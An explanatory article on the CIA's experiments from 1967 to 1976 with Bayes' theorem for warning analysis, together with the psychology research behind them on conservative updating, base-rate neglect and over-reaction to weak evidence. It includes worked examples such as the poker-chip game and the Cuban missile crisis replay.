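# Bayesian Reasoning in Intelligence Analysis

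## Bayes' theorem and the questions analysts are asked

Bayesian reasoning in intelligence analysis is the use of Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, to work out how much reports should change an analyst's confidence in competing answers to a question. Analysts judge how probable each report would be if a given answer were true, and the theorem converts those judgments into odds. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began testing the method in 1967 and was still applying it in 1976 to current questions, such as the chance of a new Arab-Israeli war. The main public record is a handful of articles that CIA staff wrote for the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, and that were released in the 1990s.

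### Why an analyst's conclusions are probabilities

An intelligence analyst tells a government what is going on abroad. *Directorate of Analysis*, a CIA brochure for recruits, describes the job as pulling together information from every available source to assess what is happening, why, what might come next and what it means for the United States. Analysts inform the decisions of the president, cabinet members, the military and others, but do not make policy.

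Few of these questions have a certain answer when someone needs one. Jack Zlotnick, who had taken part in the CIA tests as an analyst, wrote in a 1970 paper on those tests, *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, that this is because the evidence is incomplete. Analysts write "very likely", "possibly" or "better than even chance" because the evidence is consistent with more than one answer. Critics accuse them of talking like an oracle whose prophecies cover every outcome. Zlotnick replied that analysts would serve the government worse by overstating what they know.

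The CIA's early work on Bayes' theorem concentrated on strategic warning, which tells a government that an enemy may be about to attack. Ramsey and Boerner, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, distinguished this from tactical warning, which relies on detection devices and can come only once an attack has begun. Strategic warning comes before the launch and depends on an estimate of what the enemy intends.

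Intentions are hard to observe. In 1961 the US agencies wrote in a joint National Intelligence Estimate, *Probable Intelligence Warning of Soviet Attack on the US*, that they had no access to the highest Soviet deliberations and might never get it. They would have to reason from indirect signs such as bomber and submarine movements, heavier censorship or the sudden recall of officials from Western countries. Even extensive military preparations could fit a Soviet leadership that meant only to threaten, to deter or to be ready to hit back. Any warning would therefore be "a judgment of probability rather than an unequivocal warning".

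In *Strategic Warning*, Cynthia Grabo drew on some two decades as a warning specialist to argue that the signs of an attack often do not become clearer as the day approaches. Large troop and supply movements, which outsiders can see most easily, may start months ahead. The preparations left for the last few days are small and easy to hide, so there can be an apparent lull just before the assault. Grabo also cited a study of 162 operations with a set date, about 44 per cent of which started late. In the winter of 1939–40 a German officer, Colonel Hans Oster, gave the Dutch nearly every date that Hitler chose for attacking them. Hitler reportedly postponed the attack 29 times, so even with this excellent source the Dutch had to judge how likely an attack was, and they did not alert their forces when the real date came.

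Charles Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, described warning as the assignment of probabilities to hypotheses, which are rival answers to an intelligence question. In August 1969, after months of tension between Moscow and Beijing, the CIA had two hypotheses: that the Soviet Union would try to destroy China's young nuclear capability within the next month, and that it would not. Officials usually ask analysts directly for the probability of each hypothesis. With Bayes' theorem, they can instead ask how probable each piece of evidence would be if an attack were coming and if it were not, then calculate how the evidence changes the probability of an attack.

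### The theorem in two forms

The theorem takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on the subject came before the Royal Society in 1763, after Bayes's death. For a hypothesis H and an item of evidence E, it runs:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) ÷ P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the prior probability, the probability of the hypothesis before the analyst considers the new item. P(E|H) is the likelihood, the probability that the item would appear if the hypothesis were true. P(H|E) is the posterior or revised probability, the probability of the hypothesis after the analyst has taken the item into account. P(E) is the overall probability of seeing the item. To find it, one multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every hypothesis in the set and adds the results, which works only if the hypotheses exclude one another and together cover every possibility.

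The probability that H and E are both true equals P(H) × P(E|H), and it also equals P(E) × P(H|E). Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(E) gives Bayes' theorem.

The term "likelihood" can be confusing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls the choice of word "unfortunate, but now unavoidable." In everyday English, the likelihood of war is the probability of war, but in the theorem it is the probability of the evidence, assuming war.

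*Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, Nicholas Schweitzer's 1976 account of the CIA's Middle East reports, illustrates the difference with an example. An analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria within 30 days. Israel's finance minister then says on the radio that the country's economic situation is one of war and scarcity. The analyst judges it 99 per cent probable that the minister would say this if an offensive were planned, and 80 per cent probable if not. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099 for an offensive and 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 for no offensive. The new probability of an offensive is 0.099 divided by the total of 0.819, or 12 per cent. The remark raised the probability by only two points because the minister was almost as likely to make it if no offensive were planned.

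The CIA's first experimenters preferred to work in odds. Odds compare two probabilities: if a box holds seven red chips and three blue, the probability of drawing red is 0.7 and the odds in favour of red are 7 to 3. To go back from odds of *a* to *b* to a probability, divide *a* by *a* + *b*. Writing out Bayes' theorem for each of two hypotheses and dividing one equation by the other makes P(E) cancel, and what is left is the equation that Zlotnick used:

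R = P × L

R is the revised or posterior odds, meaning the odds of one hypothesis against the other after the new item. P is the prior odds, before the item. (This P is a ratio of two probabilities, unlike the P( ) of the longer formula.) L is the likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood of the item under the first hypothesis divided by its likelihood under the second. In Schweitzer's example the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.24. The revised odds are therefore roughly 1 to 7.3, which is again a probability of 12 per cent.

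With the odds form, the analyst only has to judge how many times more probable an event, such as a certain troop movement, is before a war than otherwise, not whether its chance of occurring before a war is 40 or 4 per cent. In Zlotnick's example, foreign troops deploy to a border area. If the analyst thinks this twice as probable when war is imminent as when it is not, the likelihood ratio, L, is 2/1, and starting odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. Evidence is diagnostic if its likelihood ratio is not 1. An item with a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic it may be. In the CIA tests, a computer stored the revised odds, R, after each item and used them as the prior odds, P, for the next, so after the start the analysts supplied only values of L.

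### Two boxes of poker chips

Zlotnick had explained the arithmetic three years earlier, in *A Theorem for Prediction* (1967), with a gambling example that psychologists were using in their laboratories. There are two large boxes of poker chips, one with 60 per cent red chips and 40 per cent blue, the other with the proportions reversed. A gambler faces one of the boxes without knowing which, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. The gambler draws a chip, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again.

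Suppose the first chip is red. A red chip has a probability of 0.6 if it comes from the mostly red box and 0.4 if it comes from the mostly blue one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 3/2. Multiplying even starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 3 to 2 that the box is mostly red, a probability of 60 per cent. A blue chip has the inverse ratio, 2/3, so it exactly cancels a red one.

After 20 draws the gambler has seen 12 red chips and 8 blue. Eight of the reds cancel the eight blues, and each of the four left over multiplies the odds that the box is mostly red by 3/2, which makes them about 5 to 1. After 100 draws the count is 56 red and 44 blue. Twelve reds are now left over, so the odds are 3/2 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 130 to 1, a probability above 99 per cent.

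Most people find that last figure far too high. Only 56 per cent of the hundred chips are red, compared with 60 per cent of the first twenty. But the odds depend on how many more reds than blues have turned up, not on the percentage of reds, so a long run of weak evidence can add up to near-certainty. Students who played this game in experiments at the University of Michigan moved their odds in the right direction, but by much less than the theorem required.

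The starting odds matter too. If the gambler had some reason to begin at 10 to 1 against the mostly red box, the 20 draws would bring the odds only to about 2 to 1 against it, while the 100 draws would bring them to 13 to 1 in favour. Plentiful evidence can outweigh a poor starting guess, but when evidence is scarce the conclusion depends largely on that guess.

### When evidence may be multiplied

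Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only because the draws are conditionally independent. Two items of evidence are conditionally independent if, once a hypothesis is assumed true, learning one does not change the probability of the other. Since the gambler puts each chip back, a mostly red box yields red 60 per cent of the time whatever came out before. The draws are not independent for a gambler who does not know which box is on the table, because a red chip makes the mostly red box more probable and so raises the chance that the next chip will be red from 50 to 52 per cent. One draw affects the chance of the next only by changing the probability of each box.

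The property fails if the gambler keeps the chips, because the weight of each colour then depends on the earlier draws. For example, a box of ten might hold either six reds and four blues or four reds and six blues. A red on the first draw has a ratio of 3/2 in favour of the mostly red box. If the first four chips are all red, a fifth red would prove that the box is mostly red, because the other box would have no reds left.

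In intelligence work, the more common danger is counting one event several times. Suppose an assistant draws a single red chip and ten bystanders each report it. A gambler who multiplied by 3/2 for every report would get odds of nearly 58 to 1, when the correct odds are still 3 to 2. Fisk described how this could happen when several analysts list evidence. One might list a Soviet diplomatic probe to learn how Washington would react to a Sino-Soviet war, while another might list a war-related contact between US and Soviet officials. Both entries describe the same event, so it should be listed only once.

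Real crises also produce the subtler kind of dependence, in which separate events affect each other's weight. Zlotnick gave the example of a big power that has already threatened a small neighbour, stepped up its propaganda and put its forces on alert. Reports then arrive that its troops are moving towards the border, which alone would favour invasion. But after the earlier events, "no invasion" is believable only if the big power is applying extreme pressure short of war. Troop movements fit that explanation almost as well as they fit invasion, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1. Zlotnick added that two items can be independent under one hypothesis and dependent under another, which does not happen with the chips.

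### How this differs from ordinary analysis

Zlotnick named three features that set the method apart, and most of the criticism was aimed at one of them, the requirement that analysts give numbers. Critics pointed out that analysts would never agree on the exact ratio for a given item. Zlotnick answered that they disagree just as much when they write in words, though less visibly. Critics also complained that analysts are verbal people who cannot express belief so precisely, and Zlotnick replied that people have always put numbers on uncertain events by betting on them.

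The betting argument shows that people can produce such numbers, but not that the numbers are any good. The 3/2 for a red chip comes from counting chips, and nobody can count past crises that way. Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a shortened version of a classified textbook from the early 1970s, stresses that each warning problem is to some degree unique and that the data are incomplete and unevenly reliable. Much also depends on decisions the other side may not yet have made. Zlotnick had largely granted the point in 1967, writing that an analyst's ratios suggest only roughly how the analyst is weighing the evidence, and recommending that analysts run the calculation several times with different figures.

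The method also changes what analysts argue about. They assume that each hypothesis is true in turn and ask how probable the evidence would then be, whereas analysts ordinarily take the evidence as given and draw a conclusion about the hypotheses. Zlotnick saw a psychological benefit in this. An analyst on record as doubting that an attack is coming can still agree that a troop deployment is twice as probable if one is coming as if one is not, without retracting anything or losing face.

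Finally, analysts judge each item of evidence separately and use the formula to combine their judgments into an overall conclusion. This helps only if people are better at weighing a single item than at drawing a conclusion from many. Zlotnick cited psychologists' findings that they are, but added the qualification "if these are valid findings".

Zlotnick did not expect the method to replace ordinary analysis. A full estimate describes a country's leaders, popular attitudes, armed forces and economic choices, and no one can reduce that to odds between two hypotheses. Strategic warning suited the method better because the question there already has two hypotheses, attack and no attack.

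### The method from 1967 onwards

The CIA first tested Bayes' theorem in the summer of 1967, when staff applied it to the evidence available before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In September 1969 six analysts tried the method on a current question, whether the Soviet Union would attack China. From 1974 to 1976 the agency's Office of Political Research issued periodic Bayesian reports on the likelihood of a North Vietnamese offensive, Sino-Soviet hostilities and an Arab-Israeli war. A handbook on the method appeared in 1975.

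Richards Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, which uses no probabilities, later became the technique best known among analysts. They fill in a matrix, marking each item of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. One objection, repeated in a review by the US National Academies, is that the method ignores how plausible the hypotheses were at the outset, which P represents in Zlotnick's equation. Other researchers kept the probabilities and turned to Bayesian networks, which can account for connected evidence where simple multiplication fails. These networks are diagrams of variables and their dependencies, from which a computer calculates how evidence about some variables changes the probabilities of the rest.

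## Why a formula was given the job of adding up the evidence

The claim that people are better at judging one item of evidence than at adding up many came largely from the University of Michigan. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues there used US Air Force funding to study how people revise their opinions.

### People judge and a computer multiplies

The Michigan group called its proposal probabilistic information processing. Specialists give a likelihood ratio for each report as it comes in, and a computer updates the odds and shows them to a commander. The specialists never have to say how probable they think an attack is.

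Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, used missile warning to explain why the system needs people. An engineer can calculate the chance that nothing is there when a radar registers thirty doubtful objects. But someone who knows the subject has to judge how probable it is that the Soviet Union would have launched 25 reconnaissance satellites in three days if it planned to attack within the hour, because there is no way to calculate it. Edwards thought analysts already make such judgments implicitly whenever they decide that a report matters. Only arithmetic remains after that, and Edwards saw no reason to leave it to a person.

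Earlier experiments had suggested that people do this arithmetic badly in their heads. In one, the Michigan group gave students the starting probabilities, the evidence, and the probability of each item under each of four hypotheses, which is everything the theorem requires. When the theorem gave 95 per cent, the students said between 50 and 75. The group then used the bags of poker chips described above. Students who had seen 25 more chips of one colour than of the other still said 80 to 90 per cent, when the correct answer was more than 99.99. Paying them for accuracy reduced the error but did not eliminate it. Psychologists call this tendency to revise a probability less than Bayes' theorem requires conservatism.

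### An invented crisis in 1975

*Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) presents the main test of the proposal, which the Air Force report had already described at length. The team invented a 50-page history of the world from 1964 to 1975, in which NATO had collapsed, China had beaten Russia in a border war and only six powers mattered. They recruited 75 male students, taught them this history for about ten hours, gave them a hard exam and kept the 36 best, two of whom later dropped out.

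The students played duty officers in the Pentagon. They had six hypotheses about the next 30 days: a joint Russian and Chinese attack on North America, a Russian attack on Europe, a Russian attack on the United Arab Republic, a Chinese attack on Japan, some other major conflict, or continued peace. Each of 18 scenarios contained 60 items from spies, diplomats, reconnaissance satellites and missile-warning radar. One item, for example, was an estimate, based on the output of parachute factories and military boot shops, that Soviet paratroop units had grown by a fifth in eight months.

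The experimenters originally planned to ask for the probability of each item under each hypothesis. Six of them tried this on all 777 items they had written and gave up, because details with no bearing on war kept changing their answers. For example, a report that the cake at a diplomatic reception was decorated with candied flowers is more probable than one that specifies candied edelweiss, whether or not war is coming. The effect of such irrelevant details cancels out in a likelihood ratio, so the experimenters asked for ratios instead.

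For each item, eight students gave five likelihood ratios, each comparing one war with peace. The computer multiplied the ratios without showing the students the running result. Ten other students updated their odds of each war against peace after every item. Another ten named a fair price for insurance against each war, which was the team's closest imitation of a commander who reads the reports and decides what to do. The last six stated probabilities. Everyone started at 5 to 1 in favour of peace over each war.

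The groups largely agreed on which way the evidence pointed but not on how far it should shift the odds. Edwards fitted lines to the final odds, and the table uses those lines to show the odds the other groups typically gave when the computer's odds reached a given figure.

| Computer's odds, from likelihood ratios | Students keeping running odds | Students pricing insurance | Students stating probabilities |
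|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 for war | 4.0 to 1 for war | 1.9 to 1 for war | 4.6 to 1 for war |
| 19 to 1 for war | 2.0 to 1 for war | 1.2 to 1 for war | 2.4 to 1 for war |
| 19 to 1 for peace | 6.0 to 1 for peace | 4.2 to 1 for peace | 4.0 to 1 for peace |
| 99 to 1 for peace | 11.9 to 1 for peace | 6.6 to 1 for peace | 7.7 to 1 for peace |

Edwards concluded that the computer's method was at least twice as efficient as the next best method and about four times as efficient as pricing insurance. "Efficient" here means only that the method moved the odds further on the same evidence.

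Zlotnick passed the result on to CIA readers in 1967 with the same figures. In his account, students whose likelihood ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 for war said about 2 to 1, and when their ratios implied 19 to 1 for peace they said about 6 to 1, so their conclusions contradicted their own readings of the evidence. But in the Air Force report the two sets of figures come from different students, because those who gave likelihood ratios never gave final odds. Part of the gap on the peace side also arose because the computer's odds leaned more toward peace than the students' did, not because they were more sensitive to the evidence. When the students keeping running odds ended where they had begun, at 5 to 1 for peace, the computer's odds were about 12 to 1 for peace.

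Edwards summarised a study of nurses that offers better evidence that people contradict themselves. The nurses judged likelihood ratios for signs and symptoms in patients after surgery and then stated the probability of each diagnosis. Multiplying a nurse's ratios gave considerably longer odds than the nurse had stated.

Nobody could say who was right about the invented crisis, because no true likelihood ratios existed. If the evidence was as weak as the cautious students thought, their estimates were more accurate than the computer's. The writers had also made the items of evidence unrelated to one another, which gave the formula the conditional independence it needs to multiply the ratios. Edwards expected the computer's advantage to shrink, though probably not to vanish, in a story whose events followed from each other.

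In a smaller follow-up, 11 of the students judged likelihood ratios for nine scenarios, and about half of the students could see the computer's current odds. Those students moved the odds only about 65 per cent as far as the others did. They had apparently begun adjusting their ratios towards a total that looked sensible to them, so Edwards advised designers to hide the current odds.

### Why people hold back

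Having a computer add up the evidence makes sense if people combine it badly, but less sense if they misread each item, because the computer will then compound the misreadings. Lawrence Phillips tried to separate these two faults in a doctoral experiment that Edwards included in the report.

Phillips worked with six editors of the student newspaper. A computer counted how often 30 pairs of letters began and ended words in each editor's articles. "Th" began words about 12 times as often as it ended them. Without seeing the counts, the editors estimated this ratio for each pair from memory. Then they imagined one bag holding all the word-beginnings and another holding all the word-endings, watched a series of pairs drawn from one bag, and updated their odds on which bag the pairs came from after each draw. Phillips could check both kinds of judgment against the correct answer, which was impossible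 in the war game.

The editors' running odds were extremely conservative. They were about a twentieth of the correct odds when the pairs came from word-beginnings, and less than a thousandth when they came from word-endings. All the editors reported looking out for "th" and "he", and most treated other pairs as almost uninformative. Their likelihood ratios were also flawed, since five of the six judged the pairs less informative than they were and most were biased towards word-beginnings. Once Phillips had corrected for this bias, the product of the ratios fell between the editors' running odds and the correct odds, which showed that the editors were both misreading the pairs and combining them badly.

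Other researchers attributed more of the error to misreading the evidence. When students estimated how often a given bag would produce each possible sample, their distributions were too flat, as if the bags differed less than they did, and their later revisions were consistent with those mistaken beliefs. Edwards replied that these students had been judging whole samples, which already requires combining evidence.

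Wesley Du Charme, also at Michigan, suspected that people were conservative because they were reluctant to state extreme odds. In *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (Du Charme, 1969), he showed 26 students heights drawn from a population of either men or women and asked for the odds that it was one or the other. Their answers were close to Bayes' theorem as long as the correct odds stayed within about 10 to 1 either way, and too cautious beyond that. A single very tall or very short person produced the same shortfall as several less striking heights with the same total evidential weight, which is hard to explain if the problem is in combining evidence. When Du Charme told the students that the starting odds were 100 to 1, they revised accurately up to nearly 1,000 to 1. They seemed reluctant to move more than about a factor of ten from the starting odds. A second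 experiment, using the lengths of fish from made-up species, gave the same pattern.

Students may also have doubted what experimenters told them. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models a person who acts on a blend of the stated odds and the odds they would have presumed anyway. Someone who hears that a bag is 70 per cent red, privately presumes 50, and trusts the two equally will act as if the bag were 60 per cent red. This cuts the likelihood ratio of a red chip from 7/3 to 3/2. On this account, some conservatism is a sensible response to an unfamiliar laboratory. The model is theoretical and does not measure how much the Michigan students doubted the experimenters.

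### Neglected base rates and weak evidence

People who revise their beliefs conservatively stay too close to their starting odds. In the 1970s psychologists found people making the opposite mistake, ignoring the starting odds, and called it base-rate neglect. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973, people read a personality sketch and judged whether it described an engineer or a lawyer. They gave much the same answer whether engineers made up 70 per cent or 30 per cent of the group the sketch was said to come from.

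In the well-known cab problem, 85 per cent of a city's cabs belong to one company and 15 per cent to another. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time says that a cab in a hit-and-run accident belonged to the smaller company. Many people put the probability that the witness is right at 80 per cent. The correct answer is about 41 per cent, because the likelihood ratio of 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2) changes the starting odds from 15 to 85 to 60 to 85.

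Shavit (2026) points out in *Two base rates, two weights* that base-rate neglect and conservatism look like opposites, but that conservative answers alone do not show whether a person overrates the starting odds or underrates the evidence. Shavit also cites researchers who dispute that base-rate neglect is universal.

An advantage of the Michigan arrangement is that the computer always includes the starting odds, but an analyst's mistake can make it count them twice. Shavit describes doctors who confuse how often patients with a disease test positive with how probable the disease is after a positive test. An analyst who makes the same mistake when asked for a likelihood will give a judgment about the hypothesis that already includes the starting odds. The Michigan group spent much of its training time warning students against this.

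More recent experiments have challenged the idea that people are generally conservative. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) noted that, across about 500 experimental conditions in a survey of the poker-chip literature, when people saw a single item, it was never weaker evidence than a draw from a 60–40 bag. They tested 500 people on a wider range of evidence strengths. Each participant saw one card from either a green deck with more spades than diamonds or a purple deck with more diamonds than spades, and stated the probability of each deck. As expected, people adjusted their estimates too little on strong evidence. They adjusted too much on evidence weaker than 60–40, and treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were.

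In a 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues estimated that people switch from over-reacting to under-reacting when a card has a 64 per cent chance of coming from the deck it favours, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Most intelligence evidence is probably weaker than that. The two sample ratios Zlotnick printed from the CIA's Cuban test were 1.2 and 1.5.

The pattern also appeared outside the card game. Basketball fans over-reacted to a basket in the first quarter of a hypothetical game, when it means little, and under-reacted to one in the fourth. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in sports betting or stock-index options, so Augenblick and colleagues used the fact that, when people update correctly, their beliefs move on average only as much as their uncertainty falls. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little as it came close.

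Results from Michigan had hinted at this. Edwards reproduced scores for 12 students in the original chip experiments, where 1 means a revision of the correct size on a logarithmic scale. The students revised too little with 85–15 bags (0.32) and 70–30 bags (0.52), but too much with 55–45 bags (1.42).

Psychologists and economists do not agree on what drives these errors. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predicted that people over-react when the situation is complex and the signals noisy, and under-react when it is simple and the signals precise. Their experiments supported this. Judging a war warning is much more like the complex case than judging chips drawn from a bag is. Bastianello and Imas, in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, found that people who overlook several features of a problem at once can over-react to both weak and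 strong evidence.

The wording of the question matters as well. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information under-reacted when inferring a hidden state but over-reacted when forecasting an outcome. So an analyst might update too little on whether Moscow has decided to attack and too much on whether it will. Kwon, Shleifer and colleagues (2025) found that irrelevant changes to a problem's description also shift people's estimates. Given these results, an agency could not simply measure its analysts' conservatism once and correct for it.

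### What the multiplication still gains

If people misjudge single items of evidence, a computer that multiplies their judgments will multiply the errors too. This matters less when the errors are unrelated from one item to the next than when they share a direction, because unrelated errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, the total from consistent evidence grows in proportion to the number of items, while the total from unrelated errors grows only with the square root of that number. Over many items, unrelated errors therefore become small relative to the evidence.

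Multiplying ratios compounds any bias that they share. One of Phillips's editors overstated the ratios in favour of word-beginnings by a factor of about 1.32, which is too small to notice in any single judgment. After ten pairs, this bias had multiplied the odds by 16. Before Phillips removed it, one set of combined odds pointed to the wrong bag. Edwards described the multiplied ratios as far superior to the editors' running odds, but Phillips could make the correction only because he knew the right answers, which an intelligence agency does not have.

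Over-reaction to weak evidence has the same effect when the items point the same way. The curve fitted by Augenblick and colleagues implies that people treat an item with a true likelihood ratio of 1.2 as if the ratio were about 1.27. Twenty such items should turn even odds into about 38 to 1, but multiplying the inflated ratios gives about 120 to 1. If the evidence is mixed, inflation on one side offsets inflation on the other. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people respond too little to the number of signals they receive, so people who combine the evidence without a formula are likely to underestimate its total strength. Using a formula may therefore replace an underestimate with an overestimate.

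A simulated bombing exercise that Edwards reviewed shows how the method can fail. Students had to infer an enemy's target from where the bombs fell. In a simple version, calculating the answer from the students' likelihood estimates identified the target faster than asking them directly. In a more complicated version, the students seem to have replaced the experimenters' model with a simpler one of their own, and the calculated answers were slightly worse.

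Du Charme thought the discovery that people combine evidence well within a limited range had weakened the original argument for using a computer. Du Charme still considered the method useful because people using it only have to give modest numbers. Someone who judges one item at a time rarely needs to go beyond 10 to 1, while someone keeping running odds may soon need to say 1,000 to 1. A single item can be strong enough to call for an enormous ratio, but Du Charme believed that real warning systems seldom receive such evidence.

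Zlotnick made a more modest claim than the Michigan group had, that the formula could serve as a check on analysts' ordinary conclusions. If an analyst's item-by-item judgments imply odds of 19 to 1 but the written estimate amounts to 2 to 1, at least one of them is wrong. The calculation doesn't show which, but it gives the analyst a reason to go back over the evidence. The check is useful even if the ratios are inaccurate, as long as the analyst is willing to defend them.

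The computer also cannot detect a missing hypothesis. Edwards accepted that people would have to supply the list, and in the war game he tried to cover any omissions by including "some other major conflict". That hypothesis proved awkward to judge because the probability of a report under it depends on which unnamed conflict the student has in mind and how probable that conflict is.

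## Choosing the hypotheses and the starting odds

Before analysts can weigh a report, they need a list of hypotheses and a judgment of how probable each one is. Bayes' theorem takes both as given. If the list omits the enemy's actual plan, or the starting odds are far off, analysts may reach the wrong answer even if they weigh the evidence carefully.

### A list without overlaps or gaps

The hypotheses must exclude one another and together cover every possibility, because the formula divides 100 per cent among them and leaves nothing over. "Attack within 30 days" and "no attack within 30 days" meet both conditions automatically, but longer lists often don't. For the CIA's Middle East reports, Schweitzer and colleagues chose four hypotheses about the next 30 days:

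- Syria, Israel and Egypt plan no major hostilities.
- Syria, alone or with other Arab states, plans to attack Israel.
- Israel plans to attack one or more Arab states.
- Egypt plans to disavow its disengagement agreement with Israel.

Schweitzer admitted that the hypotheses did not cover everything, and quoted the Prussian general Moltke the Elder's remark that the enemy always has three courses open and usually takes the fourth. He also admitted that the hypotheses might overlap. For example, Syria and Israel could each be planning to attack the other in the same month. The analysts treated the hypotheses as mutually exclusive anyway so that they could do the calculation.

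Gaps in the list matter because the formula divides a missing hypothesis's share of the probability among the listed ones. Suppose an analyst starts by giving 85 per cent to no hostilities and 5 per cent to each of the three other hypotheses, then learns that Syria is mobilising. The analyst thinks mobilisation is six times as probable if Syria is about to attack Israel as under any other hypothesis, so the probability of a Syrian attack rises from 5 to 24 per cent. But Syria might be preparing to move into Lebanon, which would make all four hypotheses false. If the analyst had listed that too, moved 20 points to it from "no hostilities", and thought mobilisation equally probable before either operation, the probability of an attack on Israel would have risen only to 13 per cent.

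A list of hypotheses can also be too neat. Schweitzer warned that reducing a broad question, such as the future of Middle East relations, to a few specific scenarios may simplify it until nobody cares about the answer. Limited border harassment, for example, fits awkwardly into a choice between war and no war.

### Where starting odds come from

Zlotnick wrote that "there is no escaping some starting estimate". One way to make that estimate is to count past cases. Israel and its Arab neighbours fought three full-scale wars in the 25 years before the Middle East reports began in 1974, so a new war broke out in about one month in 100. Schweitzer's analysts started much higher. They generally gave "no hostilities" 70 to 95 per cent, which left 5 to 30 per cent for the other three hypotheses together. Part of the difference is that their hypotheses covered more than war, since Egypt could disavow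 an agreement without fighting and a government may drop a plan to attack. The estimate also depends on which months are counted. The analysts were writing a year after the 1973 war and may have thought that a 25-year average, which included many quiet months, was a poor guide.

Counting past cases doesn't work for an event that has never happened. Before 1962 the Soviet Union had never sent strategic missiles to another country, so a strict count would have put the probability at zero. Schweitzer warned against entering a zero anywhere in the calculation, because zero multiplied by anything is zero and no later evidence could raise the hypothesis's probability. Schweitzer used a very small number instead.

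The remaining source of starting odds is judgment, and there is some evidence that informed people can supply it. Schweitzer described a 1937 study in which Frank Klingberg asked 220 people who knew about world affairs how probable war was within ten years between each of 88 pairs of states. Their answers correlated highly with the sides that states took in the Second World War and the order in which they entered it. They could evidently rank the dangers, but the correlation does not show that their percentages were right.

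### Replaying the Cuban missile crisis

The CIA's 1967 replay of the Cuban missile crisis, reported by Zlotnick, shows how much the starting odds can matter. Analysts in the agency's Office of Current Intelligence went back to the evidence from before 14 October 1962, when a U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. They compared two hypotheses: that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba, and that it would not go that far, despite the sharp rise in its military aid that summer. They calculated the odds for mid-September, when the US agencies had published a real estimate, and for three weeks later.

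The analysts set the starting odds as of January 1962. Soviet arms had begun to reach Cuba after Anastas Mikoyan, a Soviet deputy premier, visited in February 1960. The deliveries included tanks, artillery and anti-aircraft weapons, but Moscow had held back even the ageing Il-28 light bomber, which it was supplying to other countries. It had not given strategic missiles to any ally. Agents and refugees had reported missiles in Cuba more than 200 times, but aerial photography had not confirmed any of the reports. The analysts therefore started at 1 to 10 in favour of missiles, a probability of about 9 per cent.

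They then applied likelihood ratios to the evidence from January onwards, discounting it where they doubted the source. By mid-September the odds were 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. By the end of the first week of October they were even.

Dividing the later odds by the earlier ones shows how much the evidence contributed. The odds rose by a factor of about 3.3 between January and mid-September and by another factor of 3 in the next three weeks, so the evidence multiplied them by 10 in all. This factor would have been the same for any starting odds, as long as the analysts judged each item of evidence the same way. The table applies it to three different starting odds.

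| Odds on missiles, January 1962 | Mid-September | Early October |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 (1%) | 1 to 30 (3%) | 1 to 10 (9%) |
| 1 to 10 (9%) | 1 to 3 (25%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| 1 to 1 (50%) | 3.3 to 1 (77%) | 10 to 1 (91%) |

With the same evidence, an analyst who started at odds of 1 to 100 would still have thought missiles improbable in October, while one who started at even odds would have been fairly sure of them. In the poker-chip game, a long run of draws eventually outweighs a poor starting guess. Zlotnick found that this did not happen with Cuba, because a massive collection effort had produced reports on comparatively few subjects. The analysts combined reports about the same event into one item, so they had few to work with. The stronger of the two sample ratios Zlotnick printed was 1.5, and at that strength it takes about six items from fully trusted sources, with no opposing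 evidence, to multiply the odds by 10.

Zlotnick suggested that the best an analyst could do in such a case might be to tell policymakers how far the evidence had shifted the odds since the starting date. Policymakers could then apply the shift to their own starting odds, provided those odds did not already reflect the same evidence. Someone who had grown suspicious over the summer because of the Soviet shipments, and then multiplied the resulting odds by 10, would count the shipments twice.

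The replay is weak evidence that the method would have given warning in 1962, because the analysts knew that the missiles had come. Zlotnick's rule for such replays was to choose ratios that reflected how analysts had read the evidence at the time, but nobody can be sure that knowing the outcome doesn't influence their choice. The CIA also chose a crisis that had ended in a surprise, so the replay could not show how often the same procedure would reach even odds when no missiles were on the way.

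### The estimate of September 1962

On 19 September 1962 the heads of the US intelligence agencies approved an estimate on the Soviet build-up in Cuba. A cable in the files of John McCone, the CIA's director, gives its conclusions (*Telegram 78480 from McCone, September 19*). The agencies believed that Moscow mainly wanted to protect the Castro government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They acknowledged that medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but thought a submarine base more likely. Either would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and with Soviet policy as they understood it. *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* summarised the draft as judging missiles unlikely unless Soviet policy changed radically.

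The agencies gave no odds. Zlotnick thought the replay's odds of 3 to 1 against missiles supported their estimate, and the two do agree on which hypothesis was more probable. But Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced the estimate, gave its original wording as "highly unlikely" in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), which is hard to reconcile with one chance in four.

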